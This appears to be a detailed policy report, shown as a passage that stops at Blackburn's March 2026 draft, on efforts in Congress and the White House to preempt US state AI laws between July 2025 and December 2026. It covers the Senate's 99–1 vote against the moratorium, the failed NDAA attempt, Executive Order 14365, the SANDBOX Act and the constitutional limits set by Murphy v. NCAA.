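# Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws after the Senate struck the moratorium, July 2025 to December 2026

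## What preemption is, and how the 2025 moratorium failed

In the United States, Congress and the states can both pass laws about artificial intelligence (AI). When a federal law and a state law cover the same matter, the federal law can displace the state one, which is called preemption. Since 2025, some members of Congress, backed by President Trump and much of the technology industry, have tried to preempt state AI laws. They began with a moratorium, a ten-year ban on states enforcing such laws, which the House put into a budget bill in May 2025. The Senate removed it on July 1, 2025, by a vote of 99 to 1. Supporters of preemption then tried again through the annual defense bill, a series of proposals from Senator Ted Cruz, and several House bills.

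The states have passed most AI laws so far. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) counted 38 states that adopted AI laws in 2025, and found no significant federal AI legislation as of March 2026. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, even though Trump had warned them not to six months earlier.

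### The state laws at issue

Most state AI laws are narrow. According to New York University figures cited in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. The fight in Congress has centered on a few broader laws. Some bind developers, who build AI models, and some bind deployers, who use the models in a product or service. The status of these laws as of December 5, 2026, was as follows.

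- California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to disclose their safety policies. It took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).
- California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post information on their websites about the data sets they used. The deadline was January 1, 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act covers developers of frontier models, meaning models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) dates the opening of registration to November 10.
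- Colorado's AI Act of 2024 told developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law, which Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarizes. From January 1, 2027, deployers must tell consumers when an automated system materially influences a decision about, say, a job, a loan or an apartment. They must also explain adverse decisions and offer human review.
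- California's SB 243 protects children and other users of companion chatbots. Operators must follow a protocol when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and must remind minors that they are talking to a machine. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

The effective date of Colorado's new law is somewhat uncertain. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law, but on November 20 Zweifel-Keegan still gave the date as January 1 in *A view from DC* (2026). Colorado has also passed a chatbot safety law, with draft rules due to take effect the same day.

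### The case for one rule and the case for fifty

Supporters of a national rule mostly talk about cost. A company that sells across the country has to learn and follow every state's law, and a startup has fewer lawyers to do this. The American Innovators Network, a startup lobby, called the "patchwork" of state laws a complete barrier to entry. Its statement appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a set of endorsements that Cruz's staff gathered. The network also said that state-by-state regulation was holding the United States back in an AI race with China, and Cruz's committee promoted its provision as a way to win that race. In several other endorsements, supporters spoke more generally of keeping American leadership in AI.

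Opponents answer that Congress has nothing to replace the state laws with. In a floor speech quoted by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, Senator Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee) listed the online privacy and AI bills that Congress had failed to pass and said, "you know who has passed it? It is our states." States can also try different rules without committing the whole country to any of them.

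State AI laws conflict more than they did in 2025, but still less than the lobbying suggests. Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2025, found that the feared chaos had not arrived, since most states regulated particular uses of AI and only Colorado placed heavy duties on development. California and New York have since enacted laws aimed at developers, but these mainly require disclosure and reporting, and Colorado has backed away from the heavy duties it had placed on them. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought the case for federal rules was strongest for model development, which has a national market with large economies of scale, and weakest for uses such as housing and insurance, where states know the local market.

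### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Courts recognize three ways this happens, and in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court illustrated each with an earlier case.

In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that it overrides state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, barred states from enforcing any law relating to airlines' "rates, routes, or services". Conflict preemption needs no such statement and applies when a state law conflicts with federal law. Federal law forbade makers of generic drugs to change their approved labels, so it overrode one state's injury law that in effect required them to add warnings. In field preemption, federal rules on a subject are so complete that states may not add their own, even if those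 rules match the federal ones. Federal rules on registering foreign nationals have this effect.

No broad federal AI statute is in force, so state AI laws have little federal law to conflict with and no federally occupied field to intrude on. Attempts to displace them have therefore relied mostly on explicit preemption language, whose effect depends on the wording Congress chooses.

A federal floor is a national minimum that leaves states free to be stricter. If Congress set a floor requiring developers to report serious AI incidents within a week, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. A federal ceiling is a rule that states may not exceed. The draft Great American AI Act, one of the House proposals of 2026, would have set a ceiling for model development. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) says the draft offered "one national standard" and, for three years, displaced state rules on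 building models but not state rules on how people use them. A moratorium, such as the House ban of May 2025, stops states from acting for a set number of years whether or not any federal rule takes over. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, notes that a moratorium only pauses state authority and leaves the statutes on the books.

### Orders to states: the *Murphy* test

Congress can displace state law, but it cannot give orders to state governments. The Supreme Court draws this limit, called the anti-commandeering doctrine, from the Tenth Amendment. *Murphy v. NCAA* is the leading case on the difference between displacing state law and commandeering a state government.

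Murphy v. NCAA concerned a 1992 federal law that made it unlawful for states to "authorize" sports betting but did not make the betting itself a federal crime. When New Jersey repealed part of its own ban in 2014, the sports leagues sued. They argued that earlier cases had only stopped Congress from ordering states to do something, whereas this law forbade them to do something. The Supreme Court called that distinction "empty" and struck the law down. Among the Court's reasons were that voters cannot tell whom to hold responsible when Congress makes a state keep an unpopular rule, and that without a limit on such commands, Congress could impose regulation and leave the states to pay for it.

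The federal government had also defended the law as ordinary preemption. The Court said a provision can preempt state law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives Congress and is best read as regulating private actors, by restricting what they do or by giving them rights. The betting provision failed the second requirement because it gave nobody a federal right to run a sportsbook, and a person who opened one without a license would not have violated it.

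A federal law can preempt state law even if it is worded like an order to state legislatures. The airline law says that "no State" shall enact or enforce certain laws, and the Court upheld that approach because in substance the clause gives airlines a federal right to do business subject only to federal constraints.

### Would a moratorium with nothing behind it pass?

Lawyers disagree about whether a bare ban on state AI laws resembles the airline clause or the betting law. *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium*, an article in the legal forum Just Security, called the 2025 ban "not a close case". The House text did not purport to regulate private conduct, and no federal framework governed AI in private markets, whereas the airline clause was part of a federal scheme for the whole industry. The article argues that preemption could no longer be distinguished from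 commandeering if the freedom companies incidentally gain when a state cannot act counted as a federal right. Fu and Phillips-Robins likewise read *Murphy* as requiring a federal scheme that regulates private conduct.

The fullest reply is *Moratoria After Murphy* by Riggs, a Yale law student who thinks a bare moratorium would be bad policy but constitutional. Riggs argues that under *Murphy* a preemption statute must impose a restriction or confer a right, and that a right can exist without a regulatory scheme, as First Amendment rights do. Riggs also argues that because courts strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily, even where Congress has not legislated, Congress should be able to do the same by statute.

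Riggs reads the airline clause as giving airlines a right not to be subject to certain kinds of state law. The clause does not entitle them to any particular conduct, since they must still honor contracts and obey state laws unrelated to fares or routes. A moratorium could similarly give everyone a right not to be subject to state AI laws.

The 1992 betting law forced states to keep restrictions on private people, while an AI moratorium would lift restrictions from them, much as the airline clause did. That difference favors Riggs. But the Court described the airlines' right as subject to federal constraints, and under a bare moratorium AI companies would face hardly any federal constraints written for them. No court has had to decide the question because the moratorium never became law. Drafters could reduce the risk by following Riggs's suggestion to grant people immunity from liability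 under the state laws, instead of telling states what they may not enforce.

### May to July 2025

Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, announced the ban in May 2025. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. The House passed it on May 22 as part of the budget bill that contained Trump's tax cuts. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported an estimate by Public Citizen, a consumer group, that the ban would have blocked at least 200 state laws. That count covered automation broadly, from deepfake bans to rules for self-driving vehicles. The libertarian magazine Reason put the number of AI laws at nearly 100.

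The budget bill was attractive because the Senate could pass it by a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that are not mainly about the budget. A flat ban on state laws had little to do with the budget, so Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal funding. His version, released on June 5, added $500 million for AI infrastructure to Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), a $42.45 billion program of grants to states for internet access. A state that took the new money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this.

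The design also changed the constitutional problem. Congress may attach conditions to its grants as long as they do not coerce the states, so the amount a state stood to lose by refusing mattered legally as well as politically. The two parties disagreed about that amount. Cruz's committee described an "optional" program that affected only the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* that the text put conditions on the full $42 billion. She said a later draft would let the commerce secretary withhold a state's broadband funding until it accepted the new money and the moratorium along with it. A state could have turned down a share of the $500 million without much difficulty, but few could have given up their broadband grants.

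Opposition to the moratorium crossed party lines. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, lists state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors as opponents. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the Teamsters union also opposed it. The White House's technology advisers supported the moratorium, as did Microsoft and Meta, which made it their top priority, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

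At the end of June, Cruz reached a deal with Blackburn, who feared the ban would override state laws on child safety and on performers' control of their voices and likenesses. The ban would last five years instead of ten. It would spare generally applicable laws, which cover everyone and do not single out AI, and the text listed laws on child online safety and deceptive practices among its examples. But a spared law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, Cantwell argued that social media companies would cite that phrase in every pending lawsuit over harm to children. She also argued that old state laws against robocalls would be overridden, because they treat automatic dialers differently from human callers and so are not generally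 applicable.

Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. In a statement quoted by Tech Policy Press, she said that Congress could not block state protections until it had passed its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. Cruz blamed "outside interests" and withdrew the compromise. At about 4:30 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Blackburn, Cantwell and others to strike the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against the amendment.

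The 99–1 vote exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself had urged colleagues to remove the provision after the compromise failed, and he voted to remove it. Guthrie promised afterward to keep working toward preemption. But the next attempt would probably have to pass outside the special budget procedure, and so would need 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats.

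## The attempt to add a ban on state AI laws to the 2025 defense bill

Supporters of preemption turned next to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets US defense policy. Congress is expected to pass it every year, so lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to it. The NDAA was also the last must-pass bill of 2025. In November, lawmakers were also negotiating over housing legislation and the repeal of sanctions on Syria, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*.

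### How a late addition gets into the bill

Each chamber first passes its own version of the NDAA. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, known as the Big Four, then negotiate a single text. Both chambers vote on that text, normally without further amendments. The negotiators can add a measure that neither chamber has passed, and members who oppose the addition must then accept it or vote against the whole defense bill.

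Neither chamber's version of the bill contained AI preemption, as MacKenzie noted in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, a statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that opposed the ban. Lawmakers would therefore have had to add it at this late stage. The Big Four first met to settle their differences on November 18, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Republican Says Compromise Defense Policy Bill Out Next Week* (2025).

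By custom, the negotiators consult the committees that handle an addition's subject. Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chaired House Armed Services, said that additions go in when "the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction agree", meaning the chair and the senior minority member in each chamber. Rogers did not name the committees, but for AI they would most likely be House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce. Their chairs, Guthrie and Cruz, wanted preemption, but their senior Democrats, Frank Pallone and Maria Cantwell, did not. Party leaders can settle such a dispute, and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the top Democrat on Senate Armed Services, expected this one to "go up to the leadership".

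The final text also needed 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed at least seven votes from outside their party.

### November 17 to December 7, 2025

On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News that the House was "looking at" putting the ban in the defense bill, according to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws*. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the idea a "poison pill" the same day and wrote, "we will block it."

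Trump endorsed the plan on Tuesday evening in a post reproduced in StateScoop's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. He asked for a single federal standard and told Congress, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". Duball's IAPP article *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* says that he had made no direct public statement during the summer fight and that his endorsement might win over some earlier Republican opponents.

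On Wednesday, news outlets obtained a draft executive order that would have federal lawyers sue states over their AI laws and would cut some of those states' broadband money. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, published the full draft. The White House dismissed discussion of possible orders as speculation, and by Friday it had shelved the draft, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025) reported that the delay put more pressure on Congress to act through the defense bill.

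David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led the lobbying alongside Scalise, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) first reported, citing unnamed people. A later Bloomberg story, carried by Insurance Journal (2025), listed Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the companies that had argued for a federal standard overriding state rules. Cruz was still involved, but told Fox News that "it is the White House that is driving."

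The proposal made little visible progress over Thanksgiving. House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries said on December 1 that nobody had yet brought it to the leadership level, according to S&P Global (2025). On December 2, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said both sides were "kind of dug in". Scalise conceded the same day that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision and said supporters were looking at other places. Negotiators released the final bill without the ban on December 7 (StateScoop, *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*).

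### What is known of the language

Supporters never published an agreed text. On the day Scalise gave up, *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025) reported that the precise language was still unknown. It cited an Axios report that Cruz and Scalise had both circulated text that would override state AI laws.

Most other details come from unnamed sources. On November 20, several told Axios that the proposals being circulated ranged from language copied from California's new AI law to a limited form of preemption, and that everything was still changing. Bloomberg's sources said the provision would preempt "some" state laws and was meant to prevent regulation in New York and California. Bloomberg later reported that some versions would have replaced the state rules with a narrow set of federal standards.

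Other outlets described a proposal closer to the summer's moratorium. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (Belanger, 2025) described a ten-year ban. The Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House* described a temporary bar on new state laws, while StateScoop described a ban on enforcing existing ones. The ten-year figure matches the House ban of May 2025 and may have been carried over from it, but there is no public text to confirm the figure.

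If Congress had added a federal copy of California's disclosure rules to the bill, the law would have regulated companies directly, as *Murphy* requires of a preemption statute. A ban without any federal rules would have revived the argument over whether Congress was giving orders to state governments.

### The letters against it

Opponents had no text to analyze, so they wrote to Congress opposing a moratorium in general. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), a letter from civil rights and consumer groups, went to the Armed Services leaders and the party leaders on November 19.

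Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to oppose the ban on November 25. They came from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and included the Republican attorney general of Louisiana, Scalise's state. They mainly argued that broad preemption would keep states from responding quickly to new risks, as states had already done with laws against deepfakes, spam calls and the use of algorithms to set rents, according to *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban on State*, a summary by the National Association of Attorneys General. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) quoted their concern about "delusional generative AI outputs" that endanger mental health.

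California Attorney General Rob Bonta signed that letter and had sent his own on November 21 (California Attorney General, 2025). Bonta answered the claim that state rules hold back the industry by pointing out that California regulates technology heavily and is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies. He did not object to a federal AI law but wanted it to be "a floor, not a ceiling". He also asked Congress to limit the defense bill to defense matters.

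State legislators from 43 states wrote against the ban on November 24. They said they regularly heard from constituents about online harms and wanted to keep the authority to deal with future questions about AI. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* gives the number of signers as over 290, but its party breakdown (176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent) adds up to 280.

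In a letter to their fellow Democrats, Senators Markey and Warren of Massachusetts argued that Democrats had "direct control" over the outcome and should vote against the entire defense bill if it included the moratorium (Markey and Warren, 2025). Rep. Doris Matsui of California and 80 other House Democrats objected in a separate letter that adding the ban to the defense bill would bypass the committees and revive an idea the Senate had already rejected (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). They also noted that Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53 and that OpenAI and Meta had spoken well of it, which made it harder to argue that such laws were unworkable.

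In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) on December 2, whistleblower groups supported a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers but refused to accept preemption in exchange for it. They argued that employees would have fewer violations to report if the state laws disappeared. The next day, House members wrote in a letter from the Office of Rep. Ross (2025) that a moratorium would wipe out state protections for women and girls against AI-assisted harassment. Scalise had already backed down, but the members also worried about a moratorium in "another unrelated legislative vehicle."

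### The Republican split and the supporters' reply

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called the ban "a subsidy to Big Tech". He said it would leave states unable to prevent, among other things, online censorship of political speech, harm to children, and data centers' demands on power and water. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also opposed the revived push, according to Duball. By December 2, though, her office would tell Adams only that she supported Trump's leadership on AI and wanted to protect Americans while beating China.

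Republican senators Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron Johnson had all worked to block the summer moratorium, and Hawley welcomed the news that the new ban was out of the defense bill. The three disagreed about what Congress should do instead. Hawley wanted a national standard that started with a ban on chatbots for minors, Blackburn wanted federal protections for groups including children and creators, and Johnson doubted that Congress could write a good framework.

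Supporters repeated their summer arguments about the patchwork of state laws and the race with China. They also tried to answer objections about children and states' rights. Trump wrote that a single standard could protect children and prevent censorship, and Thune said the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights". No text had been published, so nobody outside the negotiations could check either assurance. One supporter quoted by S&P Global argued that preemption would cut the government's procurement costs.

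### Why the negotiators left it out

The best documented reason the attempt failed is the defense committees' reluctance. Rogers said in November that he would oppose adding the ban because the four corners had not agreed, and later said it had "lost its momentum" and lacked support. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, Rogers's Republican counterpart in the Senate, said he had not been focusing on the ban, according to GovTech's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban*. Reed opposed it outright.

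The conclusion that the ban lacked enough Senate votes is partly an inference, because the ban never came to a vote. Markey and Warren asked Democrats to vote down the defense bill, but how many would have done so is unknown. The threat alone may have been enough to keep the ban out. *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reported on December 1 that congressional leaders would not let the AI dispute sink the defense bill. This removed the main advantage of attaching the ban to a must-pass bill, since that tactic works only if the ban's supporters are prepared to risk the entire bill.

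Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributed the defeat to the lack of a meaningful federal standard to replace the state laws. Several lawmakers said this mattered to them. Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican on House Armed Services, disliked the patchwork of state rules but did not want to remove them without "a really thoughtful framework" in their place. Schatz said that a federal standard that preempted the states "would be one thing", but that this proposal offered none. However, Axios and Bloomberg reported that some drafts did contain federal standards, so the problem may have been that the standards were too weak, or that few people had seen them.

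The secrecy of the text probably hurt the ban's chances, because opponents could assume the worst version and supporters had no exemptions to point to, though nobody on record gave it as the reason for dropping the ban. ARI's president, Brad Carson, credited a coalition of parents, faith leaders, workers and state lawmakers, in a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*. ARI was part of that campaign, and the effect of the campaign's letters cannot be separated from the effect of the doubts that Rogers and Wittman had voiced before most of the letters arrived.

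The evidence suggests that the ban failed before the Senate's 60-vote rule applied. Under the custom Rogers described, Pallone and Cantwell could withhold agreement, and Republicans were too divided for their leaders to add the ban over the Democrats' objections.

### The executive order of December 11, 2025

Trump then acted alone. In Executive Order 14365, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he kept the main parts of the November draft:

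- The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days. Its only job is to challenge state AI laws, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them.
- The commerce secretary was to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. States with laws on the list would lose access to BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, which can pay for things other than building networks, such as training in digital skills.
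- Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law could still qualify by agreeing not to enforce it while it received the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".
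- Two White House advisers were to write a recommendation to Congress for a law preempting state AI laws that conflicted with the order's policy.

A president cannot preempt state law by order, so all of this depended on courts, agencies or Congress. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told GovTech in November that the government would probably lose cases based on interstate commerce and its real aim was to make state legislators hesitate. Drew Garner of the Benton Institute for Broadband & Society estimated that about $21 billion in BEAD money remained and saw nothing in the program's statute allowing the condition. In the signed order, Trump applied the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

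The order has exceptions for state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and a state's own purchase and use of AI. These limit only what the advisers could ask Congress to preempt, not the task force or the funding condition.

A year later the order had produced no court ruling against a state AI law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 act, but the state replaced it before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FTC missed its March 2026 deadline and voted on July 1 to seek comment on a proposed statement. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted to the extent that the law conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority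 to preempt state law. Colorado's replacement of its act is consistent with the chilling effect Hall predicted, though other states kept passing AI laws.

### The White House framework of March 2026

The White House made its recommendations to Congress on March 20, 2026, in the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short list of principles with no bill text. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", a phrase it did not define. Under its proposal, states could not regulate AI development, penalize developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models, or "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their zoning powers over data centers and their rules for their own use of AI.

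The limit on regulating development would probably displace California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The framework has no equivalent federal duties to disclose safety policies or report incidents. On frontier models, it calls only for national security agencies to have the technical capacity to understand them and plan for the risks, including by consulting developers. It is less clear whether the framework would displace Colorado's new law. An employer may lawfully turn down a job applicant without using AI, so the answer would depend on whether requiring notices, explanations and human review is an undue burden.

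State child safety laws might get less protection under the framework than the December order had promised. The order exempted state AI laws on child safety, whereas the framework spares "generally applicable laws protecting children". California's SB 243 fits the order's exemption better because it applies specifically to companion chatbots. In return, the White House asked Congress to write federal rules for AI services likely to be used by minors, including age checks and features that reduce the risk of self-harm. It also suggested federal protection against unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, one of Blackburn's concerns in the summer of 2025.

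These proposals partly answered the complaint that preemption came with nothing in exchange, but EPIC still called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by June the White House was negotiating with Blackburn over a package that paired preemption with children's online safety.

### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

It is not clear whether anyone has tried to add preemption to the next defense bill, which was still before Congress in early December 2026. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee wanted to use the bill to pass their own online safety measures, which could complicate the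 talks on preemption, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (June 2026). Broadband Breakfast's November 29 list of the main attempts of the past year included the executive order, the framework and the FTC's proposed statement, but not the defense bill. A late attempt remains possible, since the 2025 proposal surfaced only after both chambers had passed their versions of that year's bill.

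## Cruz's AI framework, the SANDBOX Act and the Senate drafts of 2026

On September 10, 2025, two months after the Senate struck the moratorium, Cruz released a broader framework for AI legislation along with its first bill, the SANDBOX Act. Only the framework calls for preempting state AI laws. The Act would let companies apply for temporary waivers of federal rules. In 2026, other Senate drafts paired preemption with new federal duties for AI developers, but the Senate had passed none of them by December 5.

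### The framework of September 2025

Cruz's framework has five "pillars". The first, on innovation and long-term growth, includes the SANDBOX Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. The second concerns free speech. Under the third, Congress would set federal standards to prevent a patchwork of burdensome state AI rules. The fourth covers harmful uses of AI, such as scams, and the fifth covers human dignity.

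The framework is a list of goals, and Cruz did not publish a preemption bill with it. That autumn he worked on preemption through the defense bill instead.

### How the SANDBOX Act would work

A regulatory sandbox is a program that lets firms test products while specified rules are waived or changed. The *SANDBOX Act* bill (U.S. Congress, 2025) would place one in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Companies could ask to be excused from almost any federal agency's rules and guidance, including rules that a statute expressly requires, but not from statutes themselves. Any company under federal jurisdiction could apply if it had a business in the United States or planned to set one up within 180 days of signing an agreement. Its product would need to use AI only in part.

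Suppose a lender wants to test a model that scores loan applicants but whose decisions are hard to explain. A federal rule called Regulation B says that a lender who refuses someone credit must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. To have that requirement waived, the lender would go through these steps:

1. The lender applies to OSTP. It identifies the rule, explains why it needs the waiver and describes the benefits, which may be to consumers, to jobs or simply to its own efficiency. It also lists the reasonably foreseeable risks to health and safety, of economic damage, and of unfair or deceptive practices. It must explain how it would reduce those risks and why the benefits outweigh them.
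2. Within 14 days, OSTP sends the application to the agency in charge of the rule, in this case the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau has 90 days to decide and may ask for 30 more. If it does not answer in time, OSTP presumes that it has no objection and may proceed.
3. If the bureau refuses, it must explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely that is, and why it could not approve part of the request. The lender can then appeal to OSTP's director, who has 60 days to rule and may grant the waiver over the bureau's objection.
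4. The waiver takes effect once the lender signs an agreement with OSTP and the bureau. The lender must tell the public that it is taking part in the program, and must report any incident that harms consumers within 72 hours of its occurrence.
5. The waiver lasts two years. The lender can renew it up to four times, for a total of ten years, and OSTP must agree unless circumstances have materially changed or the lender has broken the agreement and failed to correct the problem.

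Even with the waiver, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the statute behind Regulation B, would entitle rejected applicants to a statement of reasons from the lender. Customers would keep their rights to sue for actual damages or a court order. Colorado's new law would still require the lender to explain adverse decisions made with the model.

Each year after May 1, OSTP's director would also send Congress a list of the rules that companies had asked to have waived, and recommend amending or repealing some of them. Members could turn the recommendations into a joint resolution with a fast track through committee. Senate opponents could not filibuster the motion to take up the resolution, but the bill sets no time limit for debating the resolution itself. The program would end after 12 years.

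### Whether the Act would override state laws

The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources at large companies, says the Act does not preempt state AI rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says bills of this kind function as a moratorium.

The text supports the CHRO Association's position. OSTP could waive only federal agencies' rules, and the Act preserves every provision of law not included in a waiver. It also directs OSTP to coordinate with similar state programs and to accept joint applications for projects that need "both Federal and State regulatory relief". A joint application would be pointless if the federal waiver already overrode the state's rules. A company might still argue conflict preemption in court, on the ground that a state law frustrated the purpose of its waiver, but these provisions would count against that argument.

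AI Now's comparison works better for federal rules. A company could be exempt from a federal rule for ten years, the proposed length of the House moratorium, without having to follow a new rule in its place. Waivers could also affect states, because federal law lets state attorneys general enforce some federal consumer finance rules. The Act would protect a company in good standing from civil enforcement of any rule that OSTP had waived. That protection is not limited to enforcement by federal agencies, so it would probably also stop state attorneys general from enforcing waived rules.

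### Arguments over the waivers

Supporters argue that many federal rules predate AI and can keep safe, useful products off the market. According to Cruz's release, the Act would let developers test new products, keep safeguards against fraud and health risks, and show Congress which rules had become obsolete. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Abundance Institute endorsed the bill. The law firm Steptoe called it a potentially "powerful tool" for companies that want to use AI in heavily regulated industries, and compared it to a government-wide program of enforcement discretion, in which agencies choose not to enforce certain rules.

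Cruz also cited Britain's sandbox for financial technology, opened in 2016, Utah's sandbox for all industries, opened in 2021, and the more than fifty countries that have used sandboxes for financial services. These examples show that sandboxes are popular, which is weaker evidence for his program than good results would be. Most also cover only finance, whereas Cruz's program would cover everything federal agencies regulate, including medicine and transport.

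The National Consumer Law Center joined a letter opposing the bill because it would let companies experiment under waivers of federal law for up to a decade. Supporters can answer that companies would have to disclose and reduce the risks, and that harmed customers could still sue. But some of the safeguards are weak. The Act defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer", which would seldom cover being wrongly refused a loan. The bureau would instead have to object that the practice was unfair or deceptive. The 72-hour limit for reporting incidents would also help little when a harm takes months to discover, as a flaw in a scoring model might.

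Critics also worry about favoritism, since OSTP is part of the White House and its director can overrule the agency with expertise in the subject. The director may even apply for a waiver on behalf of the government and, if the agency refuses, decide the appeal. If the director grants that waiver, any company may apply to use it. The Act requires the director to explain a decision on appeal in writing. It also lets courts review several kinds of decision, including an agency's decision on an application, but it does not clearly let them review the director's rulings on appeal or approvals that follow an agency's silence. To challenge those, opponents would have to persuade a court that ordinary administrative law covers them.

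The bill made little progress. A June 2026 copy of *SANDBOX Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup, still listed the bill as waiting in the Commerce Committee. Like every other pending bill, it will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

### Blackburn's draft

In March 2026, Blackburn, who had ended her 2025 moratorium compromise with Cruz, proposed her own national standard, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She published it as a discussion draft, which is bill text released for comment before formal introduction.

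The draft would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks, and most state laws on digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness. Generally applicable laws would remain in force. In exchange, AI developers would owe a federal duty of care, which requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft also includes the Kids Online Safety Act and federal protection for voices and likenesses. It would phase out Section 230, the law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

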